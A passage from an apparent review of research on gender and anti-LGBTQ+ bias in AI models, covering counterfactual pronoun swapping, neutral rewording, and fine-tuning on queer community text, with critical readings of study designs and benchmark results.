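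Gupta and Brown also had OpenAI's GPT-image-1 generate 100 pictures for five of the most stereotyped occupations. They report 68.5% men, compared with 84.5% for the Stable Diffusion models. This suggests only weakly that the commercial model is more balanced, because they used one prompt per occupation. Midjourney, another commercial model, looks more like Stable Diffusion. In *HumanCentric-Scenes-AI* (2026), it generated a man in 73.9% of 134 pictures for prompts that didn't mention gender. Wording still affected the results, with men in 82.1% of pictures when the prompt named the occupation and 65.7% when it described the work instead.

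Researchers can measure these differences but rarely trace them to the training data. *Evaluating and comparing gender bias across four text-to-image models* (2025) found that Meta's Emu was more balanced than the Stable Diffusion models. The study could not determine whether differences between models came from their data or design, partly because OpenAI had not disclosed DALL·E's training data.

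OpenAI's newer image models also rely on checks outside the training data. The *ChatGPT Images 2.0* documentation describes classifiers that screen the user's request, any uploaded pictures and the finished image, and the *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) describes safeguards built on the same foundations. A check on the finished image doesn't distort what the model learns about women or gay people, but it can still affect who appears. If a model shows gay men undressed as often as Fluxmania V did, a nudity check will block more pictures of gay couples than of straight ones.

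## Changing gendered wording: swapped sentences and neutral terms

Developers can rewrite training text as well as filter or weight it. One method adds copies of sentences with the gendered words swapped, so that "The engineer lost his keys" appears alongside "The engineer lost her keys". Another replaces gendered words with neutral ones, such as "fireman" with "firefighter" and "he" with "they". Swapping during pretraining weakened the link between jobs and genders. Fine-tuning models on swapped or neutral text has had less consistent effects, and much of the apparent improvement came from the fine-tuning itself rather than the changed wording.

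### How swapping works

Researchers call the swapping method counterfactual data augmentation. It needs a list of word pairs, such as "he" and "she" or "father" and "mother". A program then does the following:

1. It finds the sentences that contain a listed word.
2. It copies each one and replaces every listed word with its partner.
3. It corrects the grammar where a word has more than one possible partner.
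4. It adds the copies to the training data and keeps the originals.

The third step is necessary because some English pronouns have more than one counterpart. "Her" becomes "his" in "her book" but "him" in "I saw her", and "his" becomes "her" in "his book" but "hers" in "the book was his". A program that always replaces "his" with "her" will write "the book was her". To choose the right form, it can use a parser, which is software that labels each word's grammatical role.

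Swapping gendered words works well for "He is a software developer", because "She is a software developer" is just as grammatical and could just as easily be true. It works badly for "The lady is pregnant", because "The man is pregnant" is false of nearly all men, though it can be true of a trans man.

Swapping gendered words but not names also causes errors. Görge, Gannamaneni and colleagues (2025), in *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation*, left names off their word list because some, such as Jordan, fit more than one gender. In a news report where someone called Jackson had a message for "his friend", their program changed the phrase to "her friend" but kept the name. With a famous person, the result can be plainly false, as in "Marie Curie won his second Nobel Prize in 1911".

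### Why it should weaken a stereotype

GPT-2 tends to continue "The nurse said that" with "she" and "The doctor said that" with "he", according to *Identifying and Adapting Transformer-Components Responsible for Gender Bias* (2023). Models learn such links from word frequencies in their training data, so changing those frequencies should weaken the links.

Suppose the training data has 1,000 sentences about nurses and 1,000 about engineers, and "she" appears in 900 of the nurse sentences and 100 of the engineer sentences. The table shows how often "she" appears after different kinds of swapping.

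| Method | "She" for nurses | "She" for engineers |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 90% | 10% |
| Add a swapped copy of every sentence | 50% | 50% |
| Swap a random half of the sentences, without adding copies | 50% | 50% |
| Swap a random half of the "he" sentences only | 95% | 55% |

Adding gender-swapped copies of sentences doubles the text. Counterfactual data substitution avoids this by replacing half of the sentences instead. *Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models* (Parihar, Parde and colleagues, 2026) credits this variant to earlier researchers.

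Swapping only the "he" sentences weakens the stereotype that engineers are men but strengthens the stereotype that nurses are women. It puts more women into the data as a whole, which seems sensible if the data has too many men, but it also turns half of the few male nurses into women.

### Non-binary people and languages with grammatical gender

A list of paired male and female words leaves out people who are neither men nor women. "Sam said they were late" contains no listed word, so the program doesn't copy it, and its share of the data falls as copies of other sentences are added. When Trhlik and colleagues applied the method to their 100-million-word corpus, the copies made it about 59% larger, so the share of text without gendered words fell from roughly 41% to 26% (41/159).

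Görge and colleagues used only two genders because this was practical and allowed comparison with earlier work. Parihar and colleagues list including non-binary identities as an important next step. A program could add a third copy of each sentence that uses "they", but none of these three studies tried this.

If the program swaps every gendered word, same-sex couples remain same-sex. For example, "She married her wife" becomes "He married his husband". Straight couples also remain straight, so the method does not correct the scarcity of same-sex couples in the data.

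Swapped sentences need much more correction in languages with grammatical gender. The English sentence "The new nurse has arrived" can describe a man or a woman. In French, it is "Le nouvel infirmier est arrivé" for a man and "La nouvelle infirmière est arrivée" for a woman, so four of the five words change. Parihar and colleagues cite a method that other researchers built for such languages, but the swapping experiments below all used English.

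### Swapping during pretraining

*Pythia* (2023) tested how pronouns in training text affect four models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Starting from a saved copy of each model, researchers repeated the last 7% of pretraining with the same text in the same order, but replaced masculine pronouns with feminine ones. All four models then matched pronouns to jobs in a less stereotyped way, and the largest began to prefer the opposite of the stereotype. The models' ability to predict ordinary text barely declined.

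This is good evidence that pronouns in the data cause some of the bias. But the intervention is hardly a remedy, because the models trained on 21 billion tokens without a single "he".

In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) made a more targeted change to two OLMo 2 models, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. They used WinoBias, a test in which the model has to decide which of two people a pronoun refers to in sentences such as "The developer argued with the designer because she did not like the design". They selected pairs of sentences in which the model was right when the pronoun fitted the stereotype and wrong when it didn't.

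They then found training documents that mentioned these jobs and changed the stereotyped pronouns to the other gender. This altered 4.5% to 12.1% of the documents but only 0.4% to 0.7% of the tokens. They repeated a short stretch of early pretraining several times with the changed documents and several times with the originals, because even identical runs produced slightly different models.

Bias fell in both models, for both male- and female-stereotyped jobs. The comparison is unusually well controlled, since the two sets of runs differed only in the pronouns. But the results for the larger model come from only 29 sentence pairs about male-stereotyped jobs and 18 about female-stereotyped ones. The researchers also tested the models immediately after the change, so it is unclear whether the effect would last through the rest of pretraining.

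Trhlik and colleagues trained their small models from scratch on the corpus with swapped copies. In the original model, bias rose steadily during training. The copies largely prevented this, and the model's language ability ended close to normal. As a control, they trained another model on a corpus with the same number of random sentences duplicated. That model lost as much ability, but its bias fell only slightly, so the reduction came mostly from the swapped words rather than the repetition.

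### The Fraunhofer and Huawei pipeline

Pretraining a large model again is expensive, so most researchers test swapping by fine-tuning an existing one. Görge and colleagues, from Huawei and the German research institute Fraunhofer IAIS, did this with a four-component pipeline. They applied it to Small Heap, a 50-million-token collection of news, Wikipedia and other web text.

The first component builds the word lists. GPT-4.1 generated 300 words for each gender in each of 15 runs, and the researchers kept the words most common in the dataset. One of them then checked 324 pairs and kept 142. A word had to refer clearly to one gender, which ruled out "nurse" as a word for women, since including it would reproduce a stereotype the tool is meant to remove.

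The second component measures how unevenly the data represents the groups. Its representation score is

DR = ½ Σ |sᵢ − 1/M|,

where sᵢ is group i's share of the listed words and M is the number of groups. Small Heap contained 592,243 male words and 235,461 female ones, so men had 71.6% and women 28.4%. The score is ½ (|0.716 − 0.5| + |0.284 − 0.5|) = 0.216, on a scale from 0 (perfect balance) to 0.5 (only one gender).

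The third component filters out stereotypes. A small language model flags possible stereotypes in sentences that contain a listed word. A larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, then answers questions about each flagged sentence, such as whether it describes a group or one person, and a lasting trait or a single act. A formula based on human rankings turns the answers into a score from 0 to 1, and the pipeline removes sentences that score above about 0.63. This removed 13,452 of the 509,658 sentences with gendered words, or 2.6%.

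The filter makes some serious mistakes. It correctly gave a high score, 0.86, to the claim that men are only interested in sex and not in raising children. But a sentence in which a woman described a group as including racist, sexist and homophobic people scored 0.99, as high as an antisemitic insult about noses. The filter classified 79.9% of 134 hand-labelled sentences correctly. Only 31 of them contained a stereotype, so a program that never flagged anything would have been right 77% of the time, though the filter did catch about six in ten of the stereotypes. It can also miss crude insults, because it skips a sentence about "bitches" unless that word is on the list.

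Görge and colleagues compared two versions of the fourth component, which swaps words. Both replace male words with female ones, because men were in the majority, and neither keeps the original sentence. The plain version makes the swap in half of the sentences that contain male words. The careful version stops when the estimated balance is nearly even. It also uses a language model to choose most of the replacement words and to check each result for grammar and factual errors.

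The careful version of gender swapping skips sentences that contain a year or a word such as "president", "vote" or "war", because swapping them might falsify history. This is reasonable, but it leaves the training text about politics and war as male-dominated as before.

| Version | Sentences changed | Representation score | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | – | 0.216 | – |
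| Plain swapping | 189,667 | 0.121 | 40% |
| Careful swapping | 80,279 | 0.080 | 77% |

For the last column, one person checked 100 sentences and counted an unchanged sentence as correct if a swap would have spoiled it.

The counts imply that plain swapping turned a male majority into a female one, although the score doesn't show which gender is in the majority. If each changed sentence lost at least one male word, at most about 403,000 male words remained, against at least 425,000 female ones. A score of 0.121 therefore means that about 62% of the gendered words were now female. The careful version changed far fewer sentences and probably left about 58% of the gendered words male.

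Replacing only male words also turns some straight couples into lesbian ones. One sentence in the dataset suggested that a woman was hoping to find a celebrity boyfriend, and the swap changed the boyfriend to a girlfriend. The instructions for the checking model include the changed sentence as an example of a valid result. The program never changes female words to male ones, so it doesn't create gay male couples in the same way.

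The pipeline worked much less well for religion, where the careful version made the right decision only 46% of the time. People usually mention religion because it matters to what they are saying, whereas a pronoun is often incidental. Görge and colleagues did not test sexual orientation, but it would probably cause the same problem. For example, changing "gay" to "straight" in "She came out as gay at 19" produces a sentence that makes little sense.

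### Why fine-tuning needs a matched control

Görge and colleagues then fine-tuned three models on the altered data: Qwen3 0.6B, Llama 3.2 1B and Llama 3.1 8B, whose names include their sizes in billions of parameters. They compared the fine-tuned models with the untouched ones, as most earlier studies had done. They also fine-tuned each model on a version of the data with neutral wording and, as a matched control, on a similar amount of unaltered text from the same dataset.

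The table shows the results for the largest model. RedditBias compares how well a model predicts stereotyped sentences about women and about men, and a negative value indicates bias against women. The fifth column shows how often the model completed a sentence with hurtful language, and the last shows its accuracy on a test of common sense.

| Llama 3.1 8B | RedditBias (0 is best) | CrowS-Pairs (50% is best) | BBQ (0 is best) | Hurtful completions | Common sense |
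|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched | −4.75 | 64.1% | 0.112 | 14.7% | 60.0% |
| Fine-tuned on unaltered text | −1.16 | 60.3% | 0.016 | 12.4% | 53.6% |
| Fine-tuned on neutral wording | −1.47 | 64.1% | 0.155 | 14.6% | 54.9% |
| Fine-tuned with plain swapping | −1.41 | 63.1% | 0.056 | 11.7% | 54.0% |
| Fine-tuned with careful swapping | −1.55 | 62.5% | 0.077 | 12.1% | 54.6% |

Careful swapping seems to have reduced bias on all four tests compared with the untouched model, but the model fine-tuned on unaltered text did better on three and almost as well on the fourth. Without this control, researchers would have credited the swapped words with an improvement that fine-tuning alone produced.

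It isn't clear why ordinary fine-tuning had this effect. Training on news and Wikipedia may have moved the model away from the Reddit language that RedditBias uses. The fine-tuning also weakened the model, lowering its common-sense score by more than six points, and Trhlik and colleagues found that weaker models tend to score as less biased.

The smaller models gave mixed results. For Llama 3.2 1B, careful swapping did better than the control on CrowS-Pairs and BBQ but worse on RedditBias and hurtful completions. Some of these differences are probably noise. The published CrowS-Pairs scores are all multiples of 1/320, which suggests a test of 320 pairs, so a gap of one or two points means little.

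The effect was clearer in a simpler test, in which each model completed sentences such as "The nurse is a" and "The engineer is a" 100 times, for ten jobs associated with women and ten with men. The table, calculated from the published scores, shows the female share of the gendered words in Llama 3.1 8B's completions.

| Llama 3.1 8B | Jobs associated with women | Jobs associated with men | Gap (points) |
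|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 71% | 21% | 50 |
| Fine-tuned on unaltered text | 60% | 20% | 40 |
| Fine-tuned on neutral wording | 55% | 23% | 32 |
| Fine-tuned with plain swapping | 85% | 64% | 21 |
| Fine-tuned with careful swapping | 74% | 47% | 27 |

Careful swapping, unlike fine-tuning on unaltered text, made the model almost equally likely to use male and female words for engineers and mechanics. But it also made the model use female words even more often for nurses and secretaries. Görge and colleagues attribute this increase to changing only male words, which also raised "she" from 90% to 95% for nurses in the invented example above. The gap between the two groups of jobs narrowed, so the link between job and gender weakened, but the model used more female words overall. This shift was largest in the smallest model. After plain swapping, 98% of its gendered words were female for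 jobs associated with women and about 85% for jobs associated with men.

These results can be reconciled with the pretraining experiments. Nadkarni and colleagues also found that swapping weakened the link between jobs and pronouns. Broader tests cover many stereotypes unrelated to which pronoun follows a job. Görge and colleagues add that their fine-tuning data, at 18.7 million tokens, may have been too small to undo what the models had learned from far larger collections.

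The swapped datasets had also been through the stereotype filter, so the comparison with the control measures the combined effect of filtering and swapping. Separating the two effects would require a model trained on filtered but unswapped text.

### Adding context to the swapped sentences

Swapping can also harm a model's language ability. Parihar and colleagues think this happens because swapped sentences differ from the text the model was first trained on. They swapped the gendered words in a collection of news commentary, then had Llama 3 8B rewrite each sentence with more context.

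They also scored how uncertain each rewritten sentence's meaning was for the model they were going to fine-tune, and discarded the 30% with the highest scores. To calculate the score, a program generates several rephrasings of a sentence and groups those that mean the same thing. The score is 0 if all the rephrasings fall into one group, and log 2, or about 0.69, if they split evenly between two.

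The researchers tested five small models and reported the fullest results for two. In the table, the language score measures how often a model preferred a meaningful sentence to a meaningless one. The last two columns show how often it preferred a stereotype, and the ideal is 50%.

| Model | Training | Language score | StereoSet | CrowS-Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | None | 79.9% | 60.0% | 58.0% |
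| BERT | Plain swapping | 68.4% | 58.6% | 55.0% |
| BERT | Swapping with context | 78.7% | 57.8% | 53.4% |
| GPT-2 | None | 77.5% | 63.2% | 51.5% |
| GPT-2 | Plain swapping | 69.6% | 57.3% | 50.0% |
| GPT-2 | Swapping with context | 75.3% | 56.1% | 50.8% |

Plain swapping reduced BERT's bias slightly but lowered its language ability by more than 11 points. Its score on a measure combining the two was 56.7, compared with 64.0 without this training. Adding context recovered most of the lost ability and raised the combined score to 66.5.

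Context preserved language quality in all five models, so the evidence for that benefit is fairly strong. The evidence about bias is weaker, because Parihar and colleagues did not fine-tune a model on the original news commentary for comparison. BERT's StereoSet score fell from 60.0% to 57.8%, a change small enough that fine-tuning alone might explain it. On practical tasks, such as classifying biographies, models trained with context were mostly no less biased than those trained with plain swapping.

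Plain swapping may have done so much damage for reasons besides awkward sentences. Trhlik and colleagues found an equal loss of ability when they duplicated random sentences instead. Training time could matter too. Parihar and colleagues trained for dozens of passes through the data, and for BERT the version with context reduced bias more than plain swapping only after about 75 passes. Görge and colleagues stopped after ten passes and adjusted only a small set of added parameters, and they found that training on swapped text harmed common sense no more than training on unaltered text.

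Having Llama rewrite the sentences could also add Llama's own stereotypes to the data. Fine-tuning on sentences that Llama rewrote without swapping any words would help show how much this matters.

### Neutral terms

Replacing "fireman" with "firewoman" still ties the job to a gender, whereas "firefighter" covers everyone. In *From 'Showgirls' to 'Performers'*, Bartl and Leavy (2024) tested whether training on neutral terms reduces bias. They searched 200 million tokens of web text for words that mark gender with a prefix or suffix, such as "girl-" or "-man". The male forms were far more common.

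| Male form | Uses | Female form | Uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| spokesman | 44,004 | spokeswoman | 14,044 |
| congressman | 4,551 | congresswoman | 419 |
| businessman | 3,830 | businesswoman | 231 |
| policeman | 3,015 | policewoman | 151 |

After removing false matches such as "ramen" and "boycott", they chose one neutral replacement for each word. Sometimes a new ending was enough, as in "chairperson", but "policeperson" is not a word, so they used "police officer". "Hitman" became "assassin", and "man-crush" became "crush". Including plurals, the list had 692 pairs. A second program then changed "he" and "she" to singular "they".

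Bartl and Leavy fine-tuned three small models on about half a million tokens of this text. The table shows results before and after three training passes over the version with both neutral nouns and "they".

| Model | CrowS-Pairs (gender) | RedditBias (women) | RedditBias (queer people) | Hurtful completions about queer people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 56.9% → 54.2% | −1.28 → −1.54 | −1.65 → −1.09 | 14.6% → 12.6% |
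| Phi-1.5 | 55.7% → 51.9% | −1.83 → −2.71 | −0.34 → −2.16 | 14.2% → 12.9% |
| RoBERTa | 60.2% → 49.0% | −0.50 → 0.22 | 1.50 → 2.18 | 5.0% → 4.1% |

Scores for CrowS-Pairs and hurtful completions improved for every model. RedditBias scores did not, and Phi-1.5 became clearly more biased against women and queer people. RoBERTa's CrowS-Pairs score of 49.0% is close to the ideal 50%, but it combines two opposite preferences. The model preferred the more stereotyped version for 54.7% of the sentences that expressed a stereotype, but for only 40.2% of those that contradicted one.

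Bartl and Leavy compared their models only with the original models before fine-tuning, so fine-tuning alone could explain the gains. Görge and colleagues tested this with a larger dataset that Bartl and Leavy had neutralised in the same way. With Llama 3.1 8B, the model trained on neutral wording did worse on all four standard bias tests than the one trained on unaltered text.

Neutral wording did better on the job test. In all three models, the gap between jobs associated with women and jobs associated with men was 8 to 15 points smaller than after training on unaltered text. In the two Llama models, this happened without a general shift towards women. Neutral wording may therefore weaken the link between gender and jobs with less of a general shift than changing only male words. However, Görge and colleagues describe matching the amount of text only for the unaltered version, so the size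 of the neutral dataset could explain part of the difference.

### What neutral wording loses

Replacing pronouns can make a sentence ambiguous, as an example from Bartl and Leavy's data shows. "He told newsmen at the scene" first became "He told reporters at the scene", which loses nothing important. The second program then changed it to "They told reporters at the scene". A reader can no longer tell whether one person or several spoke, or whether "they" refers to someone mentioned earlier. Bartl and Leavy acknowledge that their programs did not account for the context of each sentence and may have produced ungrammatical or nonsensical text.

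Models also misread singular "they". In *FairTranslate* (2025), the small Google model Gemma2-2B translated English sentences about one person into French. When the job title and "they" were far apart, it used a plural pronoun more than 80% of the time, mostly "ils", the form for a group of men or a mixed group. In shorter sentences, a prompt with linguistic guidance led it to use a singular pronoun, but it chose "il" or "elle", which gave the person a gender. Training on more text with singular "they" might help models read it correctly, if the text makes clear whom the word refers to.

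French nouns also have a grammatical gender, so changing the pronouns is not enough. *GeNRe* (2025) describes a system that rewrites French with collective nouns. For example, "l'armée" (the army) can replace "les soldats" (the soldiers), because the grammatical gender of "armée" doesn't indicate the gender of the soldiers.

Neutral wording can also make women less visible. If a program changes every "spokesman" and "spokeswoman" to "spokesperson", the 14,044 uses of the female form disappear from the data along with the 44,004 male ones. The text no longer treats the job as male, but it also contains less evidence that women do it. In the dataset that Görge and colleagues tested, neutral rewriting reduced the number of female words and lowered the male share of gendered words only from about 72% to 65%. A model's output could stay unbalanced too. In the animal stories by Finkley and colleagues,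 models that often avoided gender still wrote many more male characters than female ones.

Neutral wording could also harm trans and non-binary people. Changing "she" to "they" in a text about a trans woman misgenders her, even though the program makes the same change for everyone else. If the data uses "they" for everybody, a model is also less likely to learn that it is some people's chosen pronoun.

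These problems arise mainly when a program removes a gender that the text stated. When the text doesn't state one, neutral wording avoids a guess. In chatbot tests by Kotek and colleagues, Gemini summarised a message from a customer buying a present for "my husband" as being about "their husband", which kept the husband without assuming the customer's gender. GPT-4o summarised a message from someone looking forward to calling Joselyn "my wife". The summary mentioned the engagement to Joselyn and used a neutral "their" for the speaker, but left out the word "wife". If the speaker was a woman, the summary no longer shows that two women are getting married.

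## Further training on text by and about queer people: WinoQueer and its successors

Filtering a dataset or swapping its gendered words doesn't add text about queer people, so researchers have tried fine-tuning models on news about LGBTQ+ people and on posts from queer communities. In English, this made most models less likely to assign a higher probability to an insult about queer people than to the same insult about straight people. Results in German were much less consistent. No study has shown that the improvement comes from the subject of the text, or that it affects what a model writes.

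### From a survey to 45,540 sentence pairs

Felkner and colleagues asked 295 LGBTQ+ adults which stereotypes had harmed them. They recruited respondents through university mailing lists, online community groups and social media. Most were American, young people were overrepresented, and Black, Hispanic and Native American people were underrepresented.

The researchers sorted the answers by identity and turned the most common complaints into 182 short phrases, such as "are sinful". They put these into 11 sentence templates with various names, pronouns and identity terms. They then made a counterpart for each sentence by changing the identity term, so "LGBTQ people are sinful" became "Heterosexual people are sinful". They replaced "gay", "lesbian", "bisexual", "pansexual" and "asexual" with "straight" or "heterosexual", and "transgender" and "non-binary" with "cisgender" or "cis". For the broader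 terms "LGBTQ" and "queer", they used all four replacements.

This produced 45,540 pairs. Each phrase appears in about 250 of them on average, often with only the name changed, so a model that has learned one insult may fail on hundreds of pairs. The pairs are therefore weaker evidence than the same number of independent examples would be.

The 20 models tested averaged 66.5% on the paired-sentence score, where 50% means no preference overall, and all scored above 50%. Average scores were highest for asexual people (75.9%) and non-binary people (70.8%), and lowest for the word "queer" (60.0%).

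### News articles and tweets

Felkner and colleagues fine-tuned 16 of the models, the largest with 1.5 billion parameters, separately on news and tweets. The news collection had 118,894 articles from American national media, and the Twitter collection had 4.3 million tweets. Both dated from 2015 to 2022 and contained about 4.1 million sentences each. Each fine-tuning run made one pass through its collection.

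The table shows the average results and the scores of four of the models. The second and third rows are calculated from the published scores.

| | Before | After news | After tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 16 models | 66.5% | 57.2% | 49.5% |
| Average distance from 50% (points) | 16.5 | 9.2 | 7.5 |
| Models below 50% | 0 | 4 | 8 |
| BERT-base (uncased) | 74.5% | 45.7% | 41.1% |
| RoBERTa-large | 71.1% | 57.2% | 58.5% |
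| GPT-2 XL | 66.2% | 65.3% | 36.7% |
| BLOOM-560m | 65.1% | 73.9% | 42.5% |

The average bias score fell by 9.3 points after further training on news and by 17.0 after further training on tweets. Felkner and colleagues report drops of 10.3 and 18.0, but the changes they list for one model, OPT-350m, don't match its scores. They conclude that text from the community is valuable for reducing bias, because tweets worked better than journalism written mostly by outsiders. *Towards WinoQueer* (2022), an earlier version of the project, had predicted this.

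The averages overstate the advantage of training on tweets rather than news. After training on tweets, half of the models tended to assign a higher probability to the insult about straight people, which pulled the average down to almost exactly 50%. The average distance from 50% was only 1.7 points smaller with tweets than with news. Two models, GPT-2 XL and BLOOM-560m, account for nearly half of the difference between the tweet and news averages.

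It is also unclear whether queer people wrote the tweets. The researchers selected them by hashtags and the bill numbers of anti-trans legislation, not by author. Many of the hashtags, such as #transrightsarehumanrights, express support for trans people, so supporters who aren't queer probably wrote some of the tweets. News reports on the same bills are likely to quote their sponsors as well as their opponents. The tweets may have worked better than the news because they were more favourable, or because short opinions resemble the test sentences more closely. Comparing tweets by queer people with equally supportive tweets by others would separate the effect of authorship from these other explanations.

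The benefit also varied by identity, though Felkner and colleagues show this only in a chart, averaged over the 16 models. Fine-tuning helped most with stereotypes about LGBTQ+ people in general and much less with those about non-binary and asexual people, the two groups with the highest initial bias scores. Training on news seems to have increased bias against asexual people. Training on tweets worked better for most groups, but news worked better for sentences about "queer" and non-binary people. The researchers suggest labelling the training text by identity and balancing it, because a collection built around "LGBTQ" hashtags may contain little about asexuality.

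### Why scores fall below 50%

Suppose a model gives "sinful" a probability of 0.4% after "Gay people are" and 0.1% after "Straight people are". Fine-tuning on thousands of harmless sentences about gay people might lower the first figure to 0.08% and leave the second unchanged, because the text rarely discusses straight people as a group. The insult would then be more probable after "Straight people are". If this happened in most pairs, the score would drop far below 50%, even though the model had learned nothing bad about straight people.

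Felkner and colleagues acknowledge that a score below 50% has no defined meaning. Some of the phrases are offensive about anyone, but others make sense only for one group. In one sentence, for example, Paul is straight and does not belong in the LGBTQ+ community. Assigning this a higher probability than the same claim about an asexual Paul lowers a model's score but hardly shows prejudice against straight people, so 50% is the wrong target for such pairs.

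### Larger English models

Menke and Hagendorff (2025), in *PRIDE*, repeated the news experiment on three newer models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They used LoRA, which leaves the original model unchanged and trains a small set of added parameters, here less than 0.1% of the total. They also added terms such as "enby" (short for "non-binary") and "demisexual" to the test.

| Model | Gender identity, before → after | Sexual orientation, before → after |
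|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 74.8% → 58.8% | 70.5% → 43.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 86.8% → 44.1% | 79.4% → 44.4% |
| Gemma 7B | 74.9% → 21.1% | 65.2% → 33.8% |

Gemma's score for gender identity moved further from 50%. Its score for "demisexual" fell from 99.6% to 1.9%. Llama 3's overall score moved towards 50%, but its score for "transgender" rose from 80.5% to 84.7%.

Mistral's scores look the best but may be misleading. Before fine-tuning, it almost never gave both sentences in a pair the same probability. Afterwards, 33% of the gender identity pairs and 36% of the orientation pairs were tied. Menke and Hagendorff treat this as a gain in neutrality, but exact ties are unusual in a working language model and could also come from a numerical fault. They don't explain how ties affect the score. If ties count as non-stereotyped, Mistral still gave the stereotyped sentence the higher probability in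 66% of the untied pairs about gender identity and 70% of those about orientation.

Veloso and colleagues used a much smaller dataset, training OLMo-1B for one pass over about 2,700 queer slang sentences (80% of their collection). The model's WinoQueer score fell for every identity, and the model became better at predicting queer slang. But the researchers tried five learning rates (how strongly each example changes the model) and chose the best partly by its WinoQueer results, so the reported improvement is probably somewhat too large.

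They also compared models trained on 25 mixtures of data. Models with lower WinoQueer scores tended to predict queer slang worse (correlation −0.34, p = 0.09). The correlation could be due to chance, but a model trained on little text about queer people may learn few stereotypes about them and also handle their writing poorly.

### German models

In *Evaluating and Mitigating Anti-LGBTQ Biases in German and Multilingual Language Models*, Morch and Braun (2026) tested a translation of WinoQueer and a new set of German stereotypes. For the new set, 103 queer people described 430 experiences of prejudice, which the researchers turned into 387 sentence pairs. The most common prejudice was that being queer is a phase or a sign of confusion (27 mentions), followed by the claim that it comes from the media, trends or a wish for attention (20 mentions). Non-binary identities made up about a quarter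 of the identity labels in the new set, compared with 4% in WinoQueer.

The researchers fine-tuned eight models on posts from Mastodon, a social network made up of independent servers, and on articles from *taz*, a left-wing newspaper that considers itself queer-friendly. Each model was trained for three passes over the combined text of 4.9 million words. Only 2,208 Mastodon posts remained after cleaning. Even at 100 words each, they would make up less than 5% of the text, so the experiment mostly tests the effect of training on newspaper articles.

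The table shows each model's overall score. The scores after fine-tuning are calculated from the published changes.

| Model | Translated WinoQueer, before → after | German survey set, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOM-560m | 44.8% → 26.3% | 56.1% → 35.7% |
| German BERT | 56.4% → 59.4% | 83.0% → 70.3% |
| GPT-2 | 39.2% → 39.3% | 64.1% → 42.1% |
| Multilingual BERT | 58.4% → 50.9% | 56.3% → 55.8% |
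| OPT-350m | 47.6% → 46.6% | 53.5% → 46.8% |
| XLM-CLM | 45.8% → 44.7% | 62.0% → 38.8% |
| XLM-MLM | 51.6% → 68.8% | 45.0% → 39.6% |
| XLM-RoBERTa | 48.9% → 46.1% | 30.2% → 44.4% |
| Average | 49.3% → 48.0% | 56.3% → 46.7% |

The average bias score fell by about 10 points on the survey set but by only 1.3 on the translated set. XLM-MLM's score fell by 5 points on the survey set but rose by 17 on the translated set.

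The averages again hide large changes in both directions. On the translated set, the models were on average 5.0 points from 50% before fine-tuning and 9.5 points after, so the training made them worse by this measure. On the survey set, the distance shrank from 12.5 points to 9.8, a much smaller improvement than the fall in the average score suggests.

The results by identity are even less consistent. This table shows averages across the eight models, calculated from their published scores.

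| Identity | Translated set, before | Change (points) | Survey set, before | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LGBTQ (general) | 39.6% | −9.6 | 56.7% | −3.1 |
| Queer | 51.0% | +1.1 | 66.6% | −20.6 |
| Transgender | 64.6% | −2.3 | 63.5% | −14.3 |
| Non-binary | 68.7% | −11.8 | 35.7% | −3.9 |
| Bisexual | 44.7% | +8.1 | 54.3% | −6.5 |
| Pansexual | 46.6% | +2.1 | 66.1% | −9.9 |
| Lesbian | 42.9% | +4.1 | 59.6% | −5.2 |
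| Gay | 56.4% | −5.5 | 58.2% | −15.4 |
| Asexual | 47.6% | +10.1 | 63.5% | −8.3 |

For five of the nine identities, the average score rose on one set and fell on the other. Individual models' scores changed far more. German BERT's score for non-binary people on the survey set fell from 84.4% to 6.3%, while OPT-350m's score for asexual people rose from 9.8% to 84.0%. Each identity has so few pairs that a handful of stereotypes can greatly change a score.

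Some of the published figures also contradict each other. XLM-MLM's total on the translated set is given as a rise of 17 points, but the average of its changes for the nine identities, weighted by number of pairs, is a rise of about 8. One figure for genderfluid people would put OPT-350m's score at 129%. The average change for asexual people on the survey set is given as −16.2, but the eight models' changes average −8.3. Even with corrected totals, the models would be further from 50% on the translated set than they were before the further training.

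Morch and Braun also calculated a "soft score", which accounts for how strongly a model prefers one sentence over another. It fell by 5.2 points on the survey set. On the translated set it rose by 0.8 points, although the ordinary score fell by 1.3. Whether fine-tuning reduced bias on the translated set therefore depends on the score as well as the model.

### What changes across languages

A literal translation can lose the stereotype. Google Translate rendered "queer" as "seltsam" (strange) about 8,000 times, and "straight" as "gerade" (not bent) about 10,000 times. Morch and Braun corrected 64% of the translated pairs, partly with scripts, and replaced the English names with German ones.

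For *WinoQueer-NL*, Beuk and Spanakis (2026) also checked whether the stereotypes exist in the Netherlands. They dropped "are groomers" and "are snowflakes", which have no natural Dutch equivalent. Forty-three Dutch-speaking LGBTQ+ people judged the 171 remaining phrases, with six to nine people judging each. Beuk and Spanakis kept each phrase that at least 30% of its judges recognised, 145 in all, and added 22 from the respondents' own experience, such as "have blue hair". The resulting test has 42,906 pairs.

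The table shows average scores before any fine-tuning.

| Identity | English (20 models) | German translation (8 models) | Dutch (13 models) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LGBTQ (general) | 68.4% | 39.6% | 45.8% |
| Queer | 60.0% | 51.0% | 40.4% |
| Transgender | 65.4% | 64.6% | 74.0% |
| Non-binary | 70.8% | 68.7% | 79.0% |
| Bisexual | 67.4% | 44.7% | 59.2% |
| Pansexual | 66.4% | 46.6% | 60.1% |
| Lesbian | 69.0% | 42.9% | 54.6% |
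| Asexual | 75.9% | 47.6% | 50.7% |
| Gay | 64.2% | 56.4% | 37.0% |
| Overall | 66.5% | 49.3% | 50.5% |

The Dutch and German averages look neutral only because high scores for some groups offset low ones for others. In Dutch, Llama-3.2-1B scored 96.4% for non-binary people and 5.9% for gay people. A Norwegian test from 2024, which Morch and Braun cite, had only 283 pairs and gave an average of 68.3%, close to the English figure. So translated tests do not always produce lower scores, though each language was tested on different models.

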